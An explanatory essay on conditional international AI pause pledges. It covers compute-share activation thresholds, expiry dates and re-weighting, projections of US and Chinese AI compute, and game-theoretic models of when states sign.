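# Expiry dates, changing thresholds and updated compute shares in conditional AI pause agreements

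## What a conditional pause pledge is and which parts of it can change

A conditional pause pledge is a state's promise to halt specified AI training once enough other states have made the same promise. Training is the long computation that produces an AI model. The pledges discussed here concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. The activation condition is the test that must be met before the pledges become binding, and the threshold is the level of participation that the test requires.

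The threshold that starts a pause can be a number of states or a share of the world's AI computing capacity. Drafters can choose a share because a few countries hold most of the chips that train large models, and a pause among a hundred states without such chips would stop very little. The pause would then begin when the signatories together hold, for example, 75 percent of that capacity. Each state's share changes every year, so a condition that looks demanding at signing may be trivial or impossible to meet three years later.

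### Why a state would pause only if others do

Suppose two states, A and B, can each pause or continue frontier training. The numbers below show how much each state values each outcome, with A's value first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gains a point by continuing, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if B continues. The same is true for B, so both continue and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies. Experts cited by Fortune (2026) used the same logic, saying that a company slowing down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

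Under a conditional pledge, each state now chooses whether to sign, and a signature binds only if the other state has signed too. If both sign, both pause and get 3. If only one signs, neither pauses and both get 1, so A can no longer end up pausing alone and getting 0. Signing never leaves A worse off than refusing, and it leaves A two points better off if B also signs.

All of this assumes that B keeps its word. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational for Washington or Beijing only if each is confident enough that the other is also under constraint. In the example, let *c* be the probability that B signs and then trains in secret. If A complies, it expects 3(1 − *c*) from the pause, against 1 from no pause, so it should sign only if *c* is below two-thirds. That limit is generous, but it falls if being left behind is worse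 for A. If A values that outcome at −6 instead of 0, it expects 3 − 9*c* from the pause and should sign only if *c* is below two-ninths, or about 22 percent.

The example also assumes that both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race. A government that expects to win the race and thinks the risks are manageable may not, and then no conditional wording will persuade it to sign. Signing first also brings no reward in this simple version. If B refuses, A gets 1 whether it signed or not, so even a small political drawback to signing would tempt A to wait. Some economists have proposed bonuses for early contributors for this reason.

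### Assurance contracts and entry into force

Economists call this kind of arrangement an assurance contract. People promise to contribute to something they all want, and the promises bind only if the total reaches a target. In all-or-nothing crowdfunding, a familiar example, a backer promises 50 dollars, and the website charges them only if the promises reach the goal by a deadline. In a pause pledge, the contribution is a halt in training, the target is the threshold, and the deadline is the expiry date.

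The analogy fails in one important respect. Fifty dollars promised in January still count as fifty dollars in June, but a state's share of world AI compute can change after it makes its pledge. A state that holds 10 percent in January may hold 8 percent a year later without scrapping any chips, because others built faster. The same pledge then contributes less towards the target.

A treaty can also make its obligations conditional on enough states joining. A state usually signs a treaty first and later ratifies it to express its consent to be bound, but the obligations begin only when the treaty enters into force. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, each treaty can set its own conditions for entry into force. Some treaties require only a certain number of ratifications. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, on greenhouse gases, required ratification by 55 states, including industrialised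 states responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It entered into force in February 2005, after Russia's ratification brought the emissions share above 55 percent. A compute-weighted pledge would work in much the same way, but would measure shares of chips instead of emissions.

Under the Vienna Convention, a state that has ratified a treaty must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose before it enters into force, provided that entry into force "is not unduly delayed". The Convention does not say how long a delay is undue. A state that ratified a pause treaty and then began an enormous training run during the wait could expect a dispute over whether the delay had become undue. An expiry date would at least set an end to that dispute. The rule does not apply to a pledge that is only a political declaration.

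### AI compute, FLOP and H100-equivalents

AI compute means the capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Discussing it requires two units, one for the work done and one for the capacity to do it.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. A newer chip with twice that speed counts as two H100-equivalents, though a conversion based on memory speed would give a different figure.

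The total FLOP that a given number of H100-equivalents can perform depends on how long they run. In practice, training runs use only part of a chip's peak speed. At 40 percent of peak, 100,000 H100-equivalents perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days.

A state's compute share is its capacity divided by the world total on a stated date. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage over China at about nine to one. Suppose, for illustration, that all other countries together hold 20 percent of the world total. The United States would then have 72 percent and China 8 percent. A threshold of 75 percent would be impossible to reach without the United States, but any threshold up to 92 percent could be met without China, the country whose absence worries American policymakers most. A compute share measures how much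 capacity a pause would cover, not whether specific rivals have joined, so a drafter who needs a certain state to join should name it in the clause.

### A sample activation clause

The following clause is an invented example, and its figures are only placeholders. The labels in brackets mark the parts that depend on time.

> Each signatory shall halt every AI training run above 10²⁵ FLOP from the thirtieth day after the signatories together hold at least **75 percent** (threshold) of world AI compute, based on the Annex's compute shares as of **31 December 2026** (share date). If the signatories have not reached that level by **31 December 2029** (expiry date), this pledge lapses.

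The expiry date limits how long a state must keep its offer open if others have not accepted it. Without it, a pledge signed in 2027 could take effect in 2040, under a different government and with different technology.

The share date determines how much each state's compute counts. As written, the clause freezes the shares of 2026. If the drafter instead refers to "the most recent 31 December", the shares update every year, a step known as re-weighting. This choice can decide whether a pause happens. Suppose a group of states held 78 of the world's 100 units of compute at the end of 2026, and all of them have signed by the end of 2028. In those two years their capacity has doubled to 156 units, while capacity elsewhere has tripled from 22 units to 66. The frozen Annex still lists their share as 78 percent, so the pause begins. On current figures they hold 156 of 222 units, or 70 percent,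 and the pause does not begin. Freezing the shares would therefore start a pause that leaves out three times as much capacity as the drafters had planned for. If the signatories had built capacity faster than other states, frozen shares could instead block a pause that current ones would start.

The 75 percent threshold can also change. The clause could require 75 percent until the end of 2027 and 70 percent after that, or tie the threshold to the capacity that remains outside the pledge. A rule that can move the threshold in only one direction is called a ratchet.

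A drafter has to settle these parts together. A late expiry date does little harm if the compute shares are current, but if the shares are frozen, the pause may begin based on figures that are many years old. World AI compute grows so quickly that even a three-year gap is long.

### Expiry, the end of a pause and the training limit

The expiry date applies only to a pledge that has never taken effect. If the signatories to the sample clause reach 75 percent in June 2028, the pause begins in July and continues past the expiry date of 31 December 2029.

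The sample clause does not say how long the pause lasts once it begins, which is a separate matter from the pledge's expiry date. A full agreement would need a way to end the pause, such as a fixed term, a vote of the parties or an agreed finding about safety. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, says that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. In a negotiation, a state that confused the two periods could press for an early expiry date to get a short pause, which would give others less time to join without shortening the pause.

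The training limit, 10²⁵ FLOP in the clause, is the amount of computation above which a run becomes illegal once the pause is in force. The cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents described above would reach it in about three days. Writers on AI policy often call such a limit a "compute threshold", so readers can easily mistake it for the 75 percent threshold. Lowering the training limit, as some draft treaties allow, makes a pause stricter for states already in it, whereas lowering the 75 percent threshold makes a pause easier to start.

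### Who took conditional positions in 2026

The conditional positions of 2026 came mostly from companies, their employees and campaigners. In January an interviewer at Davos asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing, and he replied, "I think so" (New Savanna, *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). In March the protest campaign Stop The AI Race marched to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and asked every chief executive to commit publicly to pausing if every other lab did the same. The wording from a second march in July added that the other labs must pause "credibly" (Sloan, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, 2026). Both versions set the threshold at unanimity, so a single lab can block the pause, and neither has a deadline.

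Anthropic came closest to accepting those terms. Favaro and Clark wrote that the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. They thought a unilateral pause would achieve much less, since it would mainly change which company was in front. In July, employees of the leading labs wrote in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that both companies and countries face intense competitive pressure not to slow down on their own (text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

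The best-known statements followed on 12 September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis all endorsed it within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). These were not pause pledges, since *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) states that pacing does not mean halting model training. Anthropic committed on its own to the first of his three steps, which is to have outside evaluators work inside the company. The second needs coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third needs coordination with authoritarian governments. He says the third is necessary because democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China before Chinese projects overtake them, which fits the payoff table well. *AI rivals found rare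 agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that he ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, with a ban on narrow, plainly dangerous uses as the most feasible, followed by joint testing before release and then a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

By November, Amodei had moved further from supporting a pause, or at least spoke of it more bluntly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". That is in tension with what his company had published in June. A conditional promise to join a pause can stand without burdening the company if a pause is merely infeasible, but it has no purpose if a pause is undesirable even when rivals take part.

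Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and to resume only if negotiations fail. This reverses the order of a conditional pause pledge, which has what lawyers would call a condition precedent, meaning that no one has to pause until the others join. Lifland's pause would instead have a condition subsequent, because the obligation starts at once and ends if the others stay out. His version sends a stronger signal, but it exposes the first mover to the loss that a conditional pledge is meant to prevent.

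Other schemes base the trigger on what AI systems can do. In *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Wagman likewise wants the US and China to agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research done by AI alone. These triggers avoid the problem of shifting compute shares, but they require rivals to agree on how to interpret the test results.

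*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted in May 2026, is the proposal closest in form to an assurance contract. It suggests that individual employees of frontier labs promise to stop working on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees at each lab sign. The suggested labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A website would publish running totals for each lab, with the labs' names disguised, and would keep signatories' names secret unless the trigger was met. The author did not set values for N and K, wanted to survey lab employees first, and was looking for someone else to run the project.

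The proposal sets a minimum length for the stoppage but no deadline for reaching N pledges. A researcher could sign, hear nothing for three years and then have to walk out. The author suggests letting people revoke their pledges, particularly when they leave the lab, which keeps the count roughly current. But N is fixed, so it becomes easier to reach as a lab hires more people.

No government is publicly known to have made a compute-weighted pause pledge as of early December 2026. The agreement that President Trump and technology executives signed on 29 September covers voluntary safety standards and independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Amodei also mentions White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline might help the two governments believe each other about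 a pause, but it would not commit either of them to pausing.

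## How quickly a fixed compute threshold goes out of date

A drafter who sets a 75 percent threshold in an activation clause needs to know what meeting it will require in two or three years. That depends on how fast the signatories add chips compared with everyone else. It can be calculated with a short formula, and the national estimates published in 2026 are good enough for a first calculation.

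### The share-drift formula

If the signatories hold *M* units of compute and the outsiders hold *O* units, the signatories' share *s* is *M*/(*M* + *O*), and their odds are *M*/*O*, which equals *s*/(1 − *s*). A share of 75 percent means odds of 3, because the signatories hold three units for every unit the outsiders hold.

Over the next year the signatories' compute grows by a factor *g* and the outsiders' by a factor *h*. The signatories now hold *gM* and the outsiders *hO*, so:

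> new odds = old odds × *g*/*h*

To turn odds back into a share, divide them by one plus themselves.

A coalition with 60 percent of world compute would fall to 50 percent in a year if its members doubled their capacity while outsiders tripled theirs. Its odds start at 1.5, and multiplying them by *g*/*h*, which is two-thirds, gives odds of 1. Counting units gives the same result, since the coalition's 60 units and the outsiders' 40 both become 120. A second such year would leave the coalition with 40 percent.

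Over *n* years the odds change by (*g*/*h*)ⁿ. Solving for *n* gives the time until a coalition crosses a particular threshold:

> *n* = ln(threshold odds ÷ current odds) ÷ ln(*g*/*h*)

If the clause had required 55 percent, the coalition in the example would have dropped below it after about six months.

World growth does not appear in the formula. If every state triples its capacity, every share stays the same, because shares change only when growth rates differ. *g* is the growth of the coalition's total, so it depends mostly on the largest member. If a state with 50 units doubles and a partner with 10 units quadruples, their total grows by a factor of 2.33 rather than 3, the simple average of their growth factors.

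Very high thresholds are less stable than they look. If the ratio of coalition to outside compute again falls by a third in a year, a coalition that starts with 95 percent of compute still has 92.7 percent. But the outsiders' share rises from 5 percent to 7.3, an increase of nearly half. A drafter who chose 95 percent to keep the outside share small should therefore track that share.

We can estimate the ratio *g*/*h* from past shares. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings from a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) at 63 percent of the world's cumulative AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Their odds rose from 1.70 to 2.45 in seven quarters, which gives a *g*/*h* of about 1.23 a year. At that rate, the five companies would have passed a 70 percent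 threshold in under two years.

### Growth of the stock and growth of sales

The stock of compute is all existing capacity, while sales are the capacity chipmakers add in a given period. The two grow at different rates, and headline writers often confuse them.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, after growth of 3.3× a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives the same growth rate. Li's newer estimate, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, is that compute capacity grew more slowly in the latest year, by 2.6×, measured at 8-bit precision. The 4.6× in the title refers to the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on the links between chips.

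Sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. In 2023 they grew roughly sixfold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) mention some signs of a further slowdown in *The Epoch Brief*, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

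The stock's growth rate would fall even if sales grew at a steady rate. Suppose chipmakers sell 1 unit in the first year and multiply their sales by 2.5 each year after that. The stock is then 1, 3.5, 9.75 and 25.4 units at the end of each year, so it grows by factors of 3.5, 2.8 and 2.6, and the factor slowly approaches 2.5. A slowdown in the stock's growth from 3.3 to 2.6 therefore does not by itself show that chip sales are weakening.

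World growth cancels out of the odds formula, but it still determines how soon new chips provide more capacity than old ones. If the world's stock of computing capacity grows by a factor of 2.6 each year, chips sold from now on will make up 62 percent of it after one year, 85 percent after two years and 94 percent after three. A state's share three years from now therefore depends almost entirely on chips sold between now and then.

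This suggests a second version of the formula, for use with sales data. Let *a* be a state's share of new compute, *s* its share of the existing stock, and *G* the factor by which the world stock grows. Ignoring chips that owners retire:

> new share = *a* − (*a* − *s*)/*G*

The gap between a state's share of the stock and its share of new compute shrinks by a factor of *G*. Both versions give the same answer for any single year.

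### The United States alone will soon pass 75 percent

Since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. Epoch AI derived the American and Chinese shares from customs records. In *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data, 何 (2026) reports that the American share of purchases rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

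If the United States had 72 percent of the world's compute in mid-2026 and keeps taking 78 percent of new compute, its share reaches 75 percent, halfway between the two figures, when the world stock has doubled. At growth of 2.6 times a year, that takes about nine months, until spring 2027. After a full year, the American share is 75.7 percent. American compute has then grown by a factor of 2.73 and everyone else's by 2.26, so *g*/*h* in the first formula is 1.21. That is close to the 1.23 for the five big companies, but the two ratios are far from independent, since American companies own most of the chips in both counts.

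The date when the United States passes 75 percent depends heavily on the 78 percent figure, which covers only half a year and comes from a secondhand report that wrongly describes Epoch as part of the University of Washington. If the true figure is 80 percent, the United States passes 75 percent in about six months. If it is 76 percent, that takes about 17 months, and if it is 75 percent or less, the United States never passes 75 percent.

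Errors in estimates of compute shares are as large as a year's change in the shares. 何 also cites an earlier Epoch estimate that put the United States at about 75 percent by the end of 2025, so on that measure the threshold may already have fallen. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts China's share of the stock at just over 5 percent by owner, while Epoch AI's May 2025 count of computing clusters by location puts it at 15 percent. Smuggling adds uncertainty, since Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and its median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. The share also depends on the unit, as China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10 percent by performance, according to 何.

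Once the American share of compute exceeds 75 percent, the United States would meet a 75 percent threshold by signing alone. It would then have to pause with no promise from anyone else, which a conditional pledge is meant to prevent.

The United States holds 72 percent of compute and all other countries together hold 28 percent, so with any threshold between those figures, the pause starts when the United States signs and cannot start without it. Thresholds of 40 and 70 percent therefore have the same effect today. Only a threshold above 72 percent would require other countries to sign as well, and in a year that figure will probably be 76 percent.

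### Which coalitions meet which threshold

The table uses the 2026 shares of 72 percent for the United States, 10 percent for China and 18 percent for the rest of the world.

| Signatories | Combined share | 50% | 75% | 85% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone except the United States | 28% | No | No | No | No |
| United States alone | 72% | Yes | Not yet; about spring 2027 | No | No |
| United States and half of the rest | 81% | Yes | Yes | No | No |
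| United States and China | 82% | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| United States and all of the rest, without China | 90% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| United States, China and half of the rest | 91% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| United States, China and three-quarters of the rest | 95.5% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With a threshold of 75 percent, the United States currently needs partners with only 3 percent of world compute, so it could start a pause with a few allies even if no rival joined.

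The United States needs 13 points from other states to reach an 85 percent compute threshold. China and the United States together fall 3 points short, so the two countries that matter most could agree on a pause and still have to wait for a third. The United States could also meet the threshold without China by recruiting most of the rest of the world.

China's signature is essential only if the threshold is above 90 percent, and that figure also changes with China's share of compute. If the share fell to 5 percent, the other states would hold 95 percent and could meet any threshold up to that level without China. With a 95 percent threshold, any group of states holding more than 5 percent between them can block the pause. The rest of the world has 18 percent, so there could be several such groups, each able to hold out for concessions.

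All these margins are small compared with the errors in the data, which strengthens the case for naming the United States and China in the clause. The percentage would then only determine how much of the rest of the world must join.

### Projections to about 2030

Disagreement about the United States is mostly about what share of new compute it will take. The following table applies the second formula to a starting US share of 72 percent in mid-2026, with the world stock of compute growing by a factor of 2.6 each year.

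| US share of new compute | US share, mid-2027 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 67.7% | 66.0% | 65.2% |
| 72% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| 78% | 75.7% | 77.1% | 77.9% |
| 82% | 78.2% | 80.5% | 81.8% |

The last row is close to the American government's own forecast. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the United States to have 80 percent of global computing power by 2028, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026). If he means AI compute, the country would have to take between 81 and 83 percent of all AI compute sold until then, depending on which part of 2028 the forecast refers to. That is slightly more than the 78 percent reported for early 2026.

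If *g*/*h* stays at 1.21 every year, the United States has about 85 percent of compute by mid-2030, instead of the 78 percent in the third row, and could almost meet even an 85 percent threshold alone. The two projections agree in the first year and then diverge, because a constant growth advantage requires the United States to take a larger portion of new chips each year, 81 percent in the second year and more after that. Extrapolating more than two years with the odds formula therefore relies on the strong assumption that this portion will keep rising.

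#### China

A country can build compute quickly and still lose share, as China recently did. According to Epoch estimates quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, Chinese companies had roughly 244,000 H100-equivalents at the beginning of 2024 and 1.16 million at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Their capacity grew 4.75-fold in those two years, while the world stock, growing 3.3-fold a year, increased almost 11-fold, so their share fell by more than half.

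If China's compute keeps growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year while everyone else's grows by a factor of 2.6, its share of the total will fall from 10 percent in mid-2026 to about 5 percent in mid-2030. To reach 20 percent by then, China's compute would have to grow by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

Whether it can do so depends largely on domestic production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The figure could be around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei has no access to foreign memory chips. The estimate assumes that American export controls continue to limit how Huawei can scale up. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, currently has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

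Other forecasts sound much better for China. Morgan Stanley data in Chip Briefing show the country's dependence on foreign AI chips falling from 90 percent in 2021 to less than 60 percent by 2025, and possibly to 25 percent over the next half-decade. Bernstein Research expects Huawei, ByteDance and Alibaba to spend $111 billion on data centres and other AI investments this year. These forecasts are compatible with Epoch's. Dependence measures where China's chips come from, whereas only its share of world compute matters for an activation clause. That share shrinks if the country becomes more self-reliant by replacing fast foreign chips with slower domestic ones.

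Projections based on announced construction will tend to understate China's capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026) left China out of its chart of planned clusters to 2030 because there is so little information on Chinese plans, and it treats its figures for existing Chinese systems as lower bounds. Lists of large sites also miss most of the world's capacity. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the more than 60 largest AI data centres, three of them in China, account for only about 27 percent of deployed compute, even with unfinished sites included.

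#### The Gulf, Europe and Asia

The Gulf has the largest planned AI clusters outside the United States and China. Epoch AI's 2025 cluster data include a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, planned for 2030. Epoch estimates its capacity at about 20 million H100-equivalents, more than the 17.1 million in Stanford's estimate of the entire world stock. Two Saudi projects, planned for 2030 and 2031, would add 6.6 million. Epoch calls these estimates very rough, since they rest on stated power capacity and a guess about the chips of 2030.

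The Abu Dhabi campus would still be a small part of the world total by the time it opened. If the stock was 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and grows by a factor of 2.6 each year, it would reach about 2 billion by the end of 2030, and the campus would hold 1 percent of it. If the stock only doubled each year, it would reach about 550 million, and the campus would hold nearly 4 percent.

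Over such a long period, growth will probably slow before the total reaches 2 billion H100-equivalents. At the campus's ratio of chips to power, that many would need around 500 gigawatts, roughly what all American power stations produce on average. With slower growth, large single projects would have more effect on national shares, and those shares would take longer to follow the pattern of new sales.

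It is also unclear which country's share of compute the campus would count toward. The Emirati company G42 is building it and American companies will help operate it, so counting by location would credit the Emirates, while counting by owner might credit mostly the United States.

France has the largest plans in Europe in the same data. Four French projects planned for 2028 total about 2.4 million H100-equivalents, less than 2 percent of the world stock at that date under either growth rate. A 3-gigawatt site in South Korea, also planned for 2028, would have about 5 million, and a site in India planned for 2027 would have about 1 million. Even if all these projects opened on time, none of the countries could decide on its own whether a 75 percent threshold is met. Several of them together could matter at a 95 percent threshold, where 5 percent of the stock is enough for a veto.

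These plans date from early to mid-2025, and some may have grown or disappeared since. The war in Iran is one reason to doubt the Gulf plans. Epoch AI thinks a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment, but would probably not derail the global build-out.

### Events that move shares abruptly

A government can change shares of new compute with one regulation, although the projections above assume that they change gradually. When the United States tightened its controls on the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold to China, official Nvidia exports to the country paused. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Huawei had since overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper specifications. By then Nvidia was preparing to export the more advanced H200, so US policy had reversed within about a year.

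American policy has since changed direction again. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 4 December 2026) describes a new round of restrictions, with more legislation on the way. It also puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, which suggests that the rules reduce China's actual share of compute by less than they appear to on paper.

Under the second formula, one year of export policy can roughly double or halve China's weight in the activation condition. Suppose a relaxed export rule lets China take 25 percent of new compute for a year, while the United States takes 65 percent. China's share of the stock then rises from 10 percent to 19 percent, and the American share falls to about 68 percent. The United States could no longer meet a 75 percent threshold alone, and a threshold of 82 percent could not be met without China. If stricter enforcement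 instead cut China to 2 percent of new compute, its share of the stock would fall to about 5 percent in the same year.

US export rules partly determine how much compute other states have, so under a fixed threshold the United States could change what the percentage means after everyone has signed. This gives it unusual influence over the agreement, and other governments may well ask for limits on that influence before they agree to a number.

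TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI notes. If a disruption there stopped its output completely and nobody else could replace it, the world stock would barely grow, and shares would stay close to where they were. A partial disruption could shift shares, depending on who still received chips. China's share would be more likely to fall, because China is about 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, according to Epoch AI.

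Product cycles cause smaller jumps. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, doubled its shipments of computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Its third-quarter shipments exceeded the capacity that Chinese companies had legally accumulated by the end of 2025. A coalition whose share is a point or two below a threshold could therefore reach it between two quarterly estimates without any new state signing.

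## Why a state would sign early or wait

A government that wants a joint pause may still prefer to sign the pledge later. Signing has advantages and disadvantages from the first day, long before any training stops, and other states will usually offer the most for a signature when it is the last one they need.

### What a signature costs and earns before the pause begins

Diplomats will probably worry most about losing leverage, because a government that has already signed has nothing left to withhold. *Collective Hold-Up* (2017), a game-theory paper, models one buyer who needs the agreement of many sellers. If the last sellers can bargain hard, the buyer expects them to take most of the gains and offers the early ones little. The published version, *Collective hold-up*, adds that a stronger bargaining position for the sellers causes more delay and leaves them worse off, at least when the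 buyer's willingness to pay is large compared with what the sellers gain from completion. In a pause negotiation, the buyer would be whichever government wants the pause most.

Domestic opposition also begins at signing. AI companies and military planners will object to a pause that may never happen, and the government has to answer them before the agreement has brought any benefit. A serious pledge would also require a state to prepare for the pause. To stop training within thirty days of activation, it has to know where its chips are, pass legislation and train inspectors. If it signs two years before the others, it pays for two years of preparation and may have to disclose information about its data centres that other states still keep secret.

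Early signatories can influence the rules, for example on how to count chips or who carries out inspections. A large state's signature may also create momentum by convincing others that the pause could really happen. Reputation is another reason to join, though a state need not sign early to earn it. Russia ratified the Kyoto Protocol late, and Henry and Sundstrom (2007), in *Russia and the Kyoto protocol*, explain its decision to ratify partly by President Putin's wish for leverage in other negotiations and for an image as a good member of the club of advanced industrialised states.

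### A model of signing now or waiting a year

In the earlier payoff table, a joint pause gave each state 3 points and a race gave it 1, a difference of 2. If these are points per year and the pause would end on a fixed date five years from now, a pause that starts today is worth 10 points more than a race, and one that starts in a year is worth 8 more. The state can sign today or decide again in a year.

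If every other necessary state has signed, this state is pivotal. Signing gives it 10 points and waiting gives it 8, so it signs at once. Now suppose the others would offer a concession worth *B* points after a year of refusal, but with probability *d* the coalition falls apart in the meantime. Waiting pays if

> (1 − *d*)(8 + *B*) > 10

If there is no risk of collapse, a state gains by waiting a year for any concession worth more than 2 points, which is the value of a year of the pause. If the risk is 20 percent, the concession has to be worth more than 4.5 points.

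The calculation is different when the others are still far from the threshold. Suppose a state that signs early loses 0.5 points through domestic opposition and preparation and gains 0.3 through influence and reputation. Suppose also that there is a 30 percent chance that within a year the others will be close enough for this state to complete the coalition, and that signing now would raise that chance to 35 percent. Signing is then worth 0.35 × 8 − 0.2, or 2.6 points, and waiting is worth 0.3 × 8, or 2.4, so the state signs by a narrow margin. If it expected a concession of 1 point for completing the coalition later, waiting would be worth 2.7 and the state would wait.

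A state may also find that the others will reach the threshold without it. In the payoff table, a state that continues training while its rivals pause gets 4 points a year, 3 more than in a race. Over five years the extra points total 15, compared with 10 for joining.

| Position of the state | Sign now | Wait or stay out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others far from the threshold, no concession expected | 2.6 | 2.4 | Sign |
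| Others far from the threshold, concession of 5 expected later | 2.6 | 3.9 | Wait |
| Pivotal, no concession on offer | 10 | 8 | Sign |
| Pivotal, concession of 5 | 10 | 13 | Wait |
| Pivotal, concession of 5, 30 percent risk of collapse | 10 | 9.1 | Sign |
| Others reach the threshold without it | 10 | 15 | Stay out |

A pivotal state will wait only if it believes that others will offer concessions for its signature and that the coalition will survive the delay. The point values are invented, and a government that fears falling behind or doubts the others' compliance would value the pause less, which would make almost any concession worth waiting for.

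### Waiting for someone else to act

More than one state may be able to complete the coalition. If the United States had signed and the threshold was 75 percent, any ally with 3 percent of world compute could start the pause by signing, but each would rather another ally did so. Economists call this a war of attrition, in which each side endures a harmful delay in the hope that another gives in first.

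*Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) applies this idea to public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped to supply them. In its model, one person can supply the good for everybody, as a single knight can kill a dragon that threatens a whole town. Everyone values the good equally, but the cost of supplying it varies from person to person, and each person knows only their own cost.

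A state that waits another month loses that month's benefit, but if somebody else acts in that month, it avoids the whole loss from acting itself. Suppose the benefit is 1 point a month, and state A would lose 6 points by acting and state B 12. A should wait only while the chance that somebody else acts in the coming month is above one-sixth, or 17 percent. B can wait until that chance falls to one-twelfth, or 8 percent, so A acts first. This is efficient because the state that loses least by supplying the good is the one that supplies it, but the delay hurts everyone. In a real negotiation, each government would also have a reason to exaggerate its domestic opposition so that it looks like B.

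Unlike a public good that one state can supply alone, a pause takes effect only once enough states have signed. States therefore start waiting for each other to sign only when the number of signatures is close to the threshold. Before that, governments mainly need to convince each other that the threshold can be reached.

### Minimum participation rules

Without a threshold, theory predicts very small agreements. In *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, his lecture notes on environmental treaties, Harstad credits Scott Barrett with the well-known result that, in the standard model, at most three countries join.

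To see why, suppose each unit of effort by any country gives every country 1 point, and a country loses *e*²/2 points by making *e* units of effort. A country acting alone makes 1 unit, because any more would lose it more points than it gained. A coalition of *m* countries counts the benefit to all its members, so each makes *m* units.

A member that leaves cuts its effort from *m* units to 1 and saves (*m*² − 1)/2 points. It loses *m* − 1 points because of its own lower effort. It loses the same amount again because each of the remaining *m* − 1 members now makes one unit less. Leaving therefore pays if

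> (*m*² − 1)/2 > 2(*m* − 1)

This is true whenever *m* is greater than 3. A country that leaves a coalition of four saves 7.5 points and loses 6, while one that leaves a coalition of ten saves 49.5 and loses 18, so the temptation to leave grows as the agreement becomes more ambitious.

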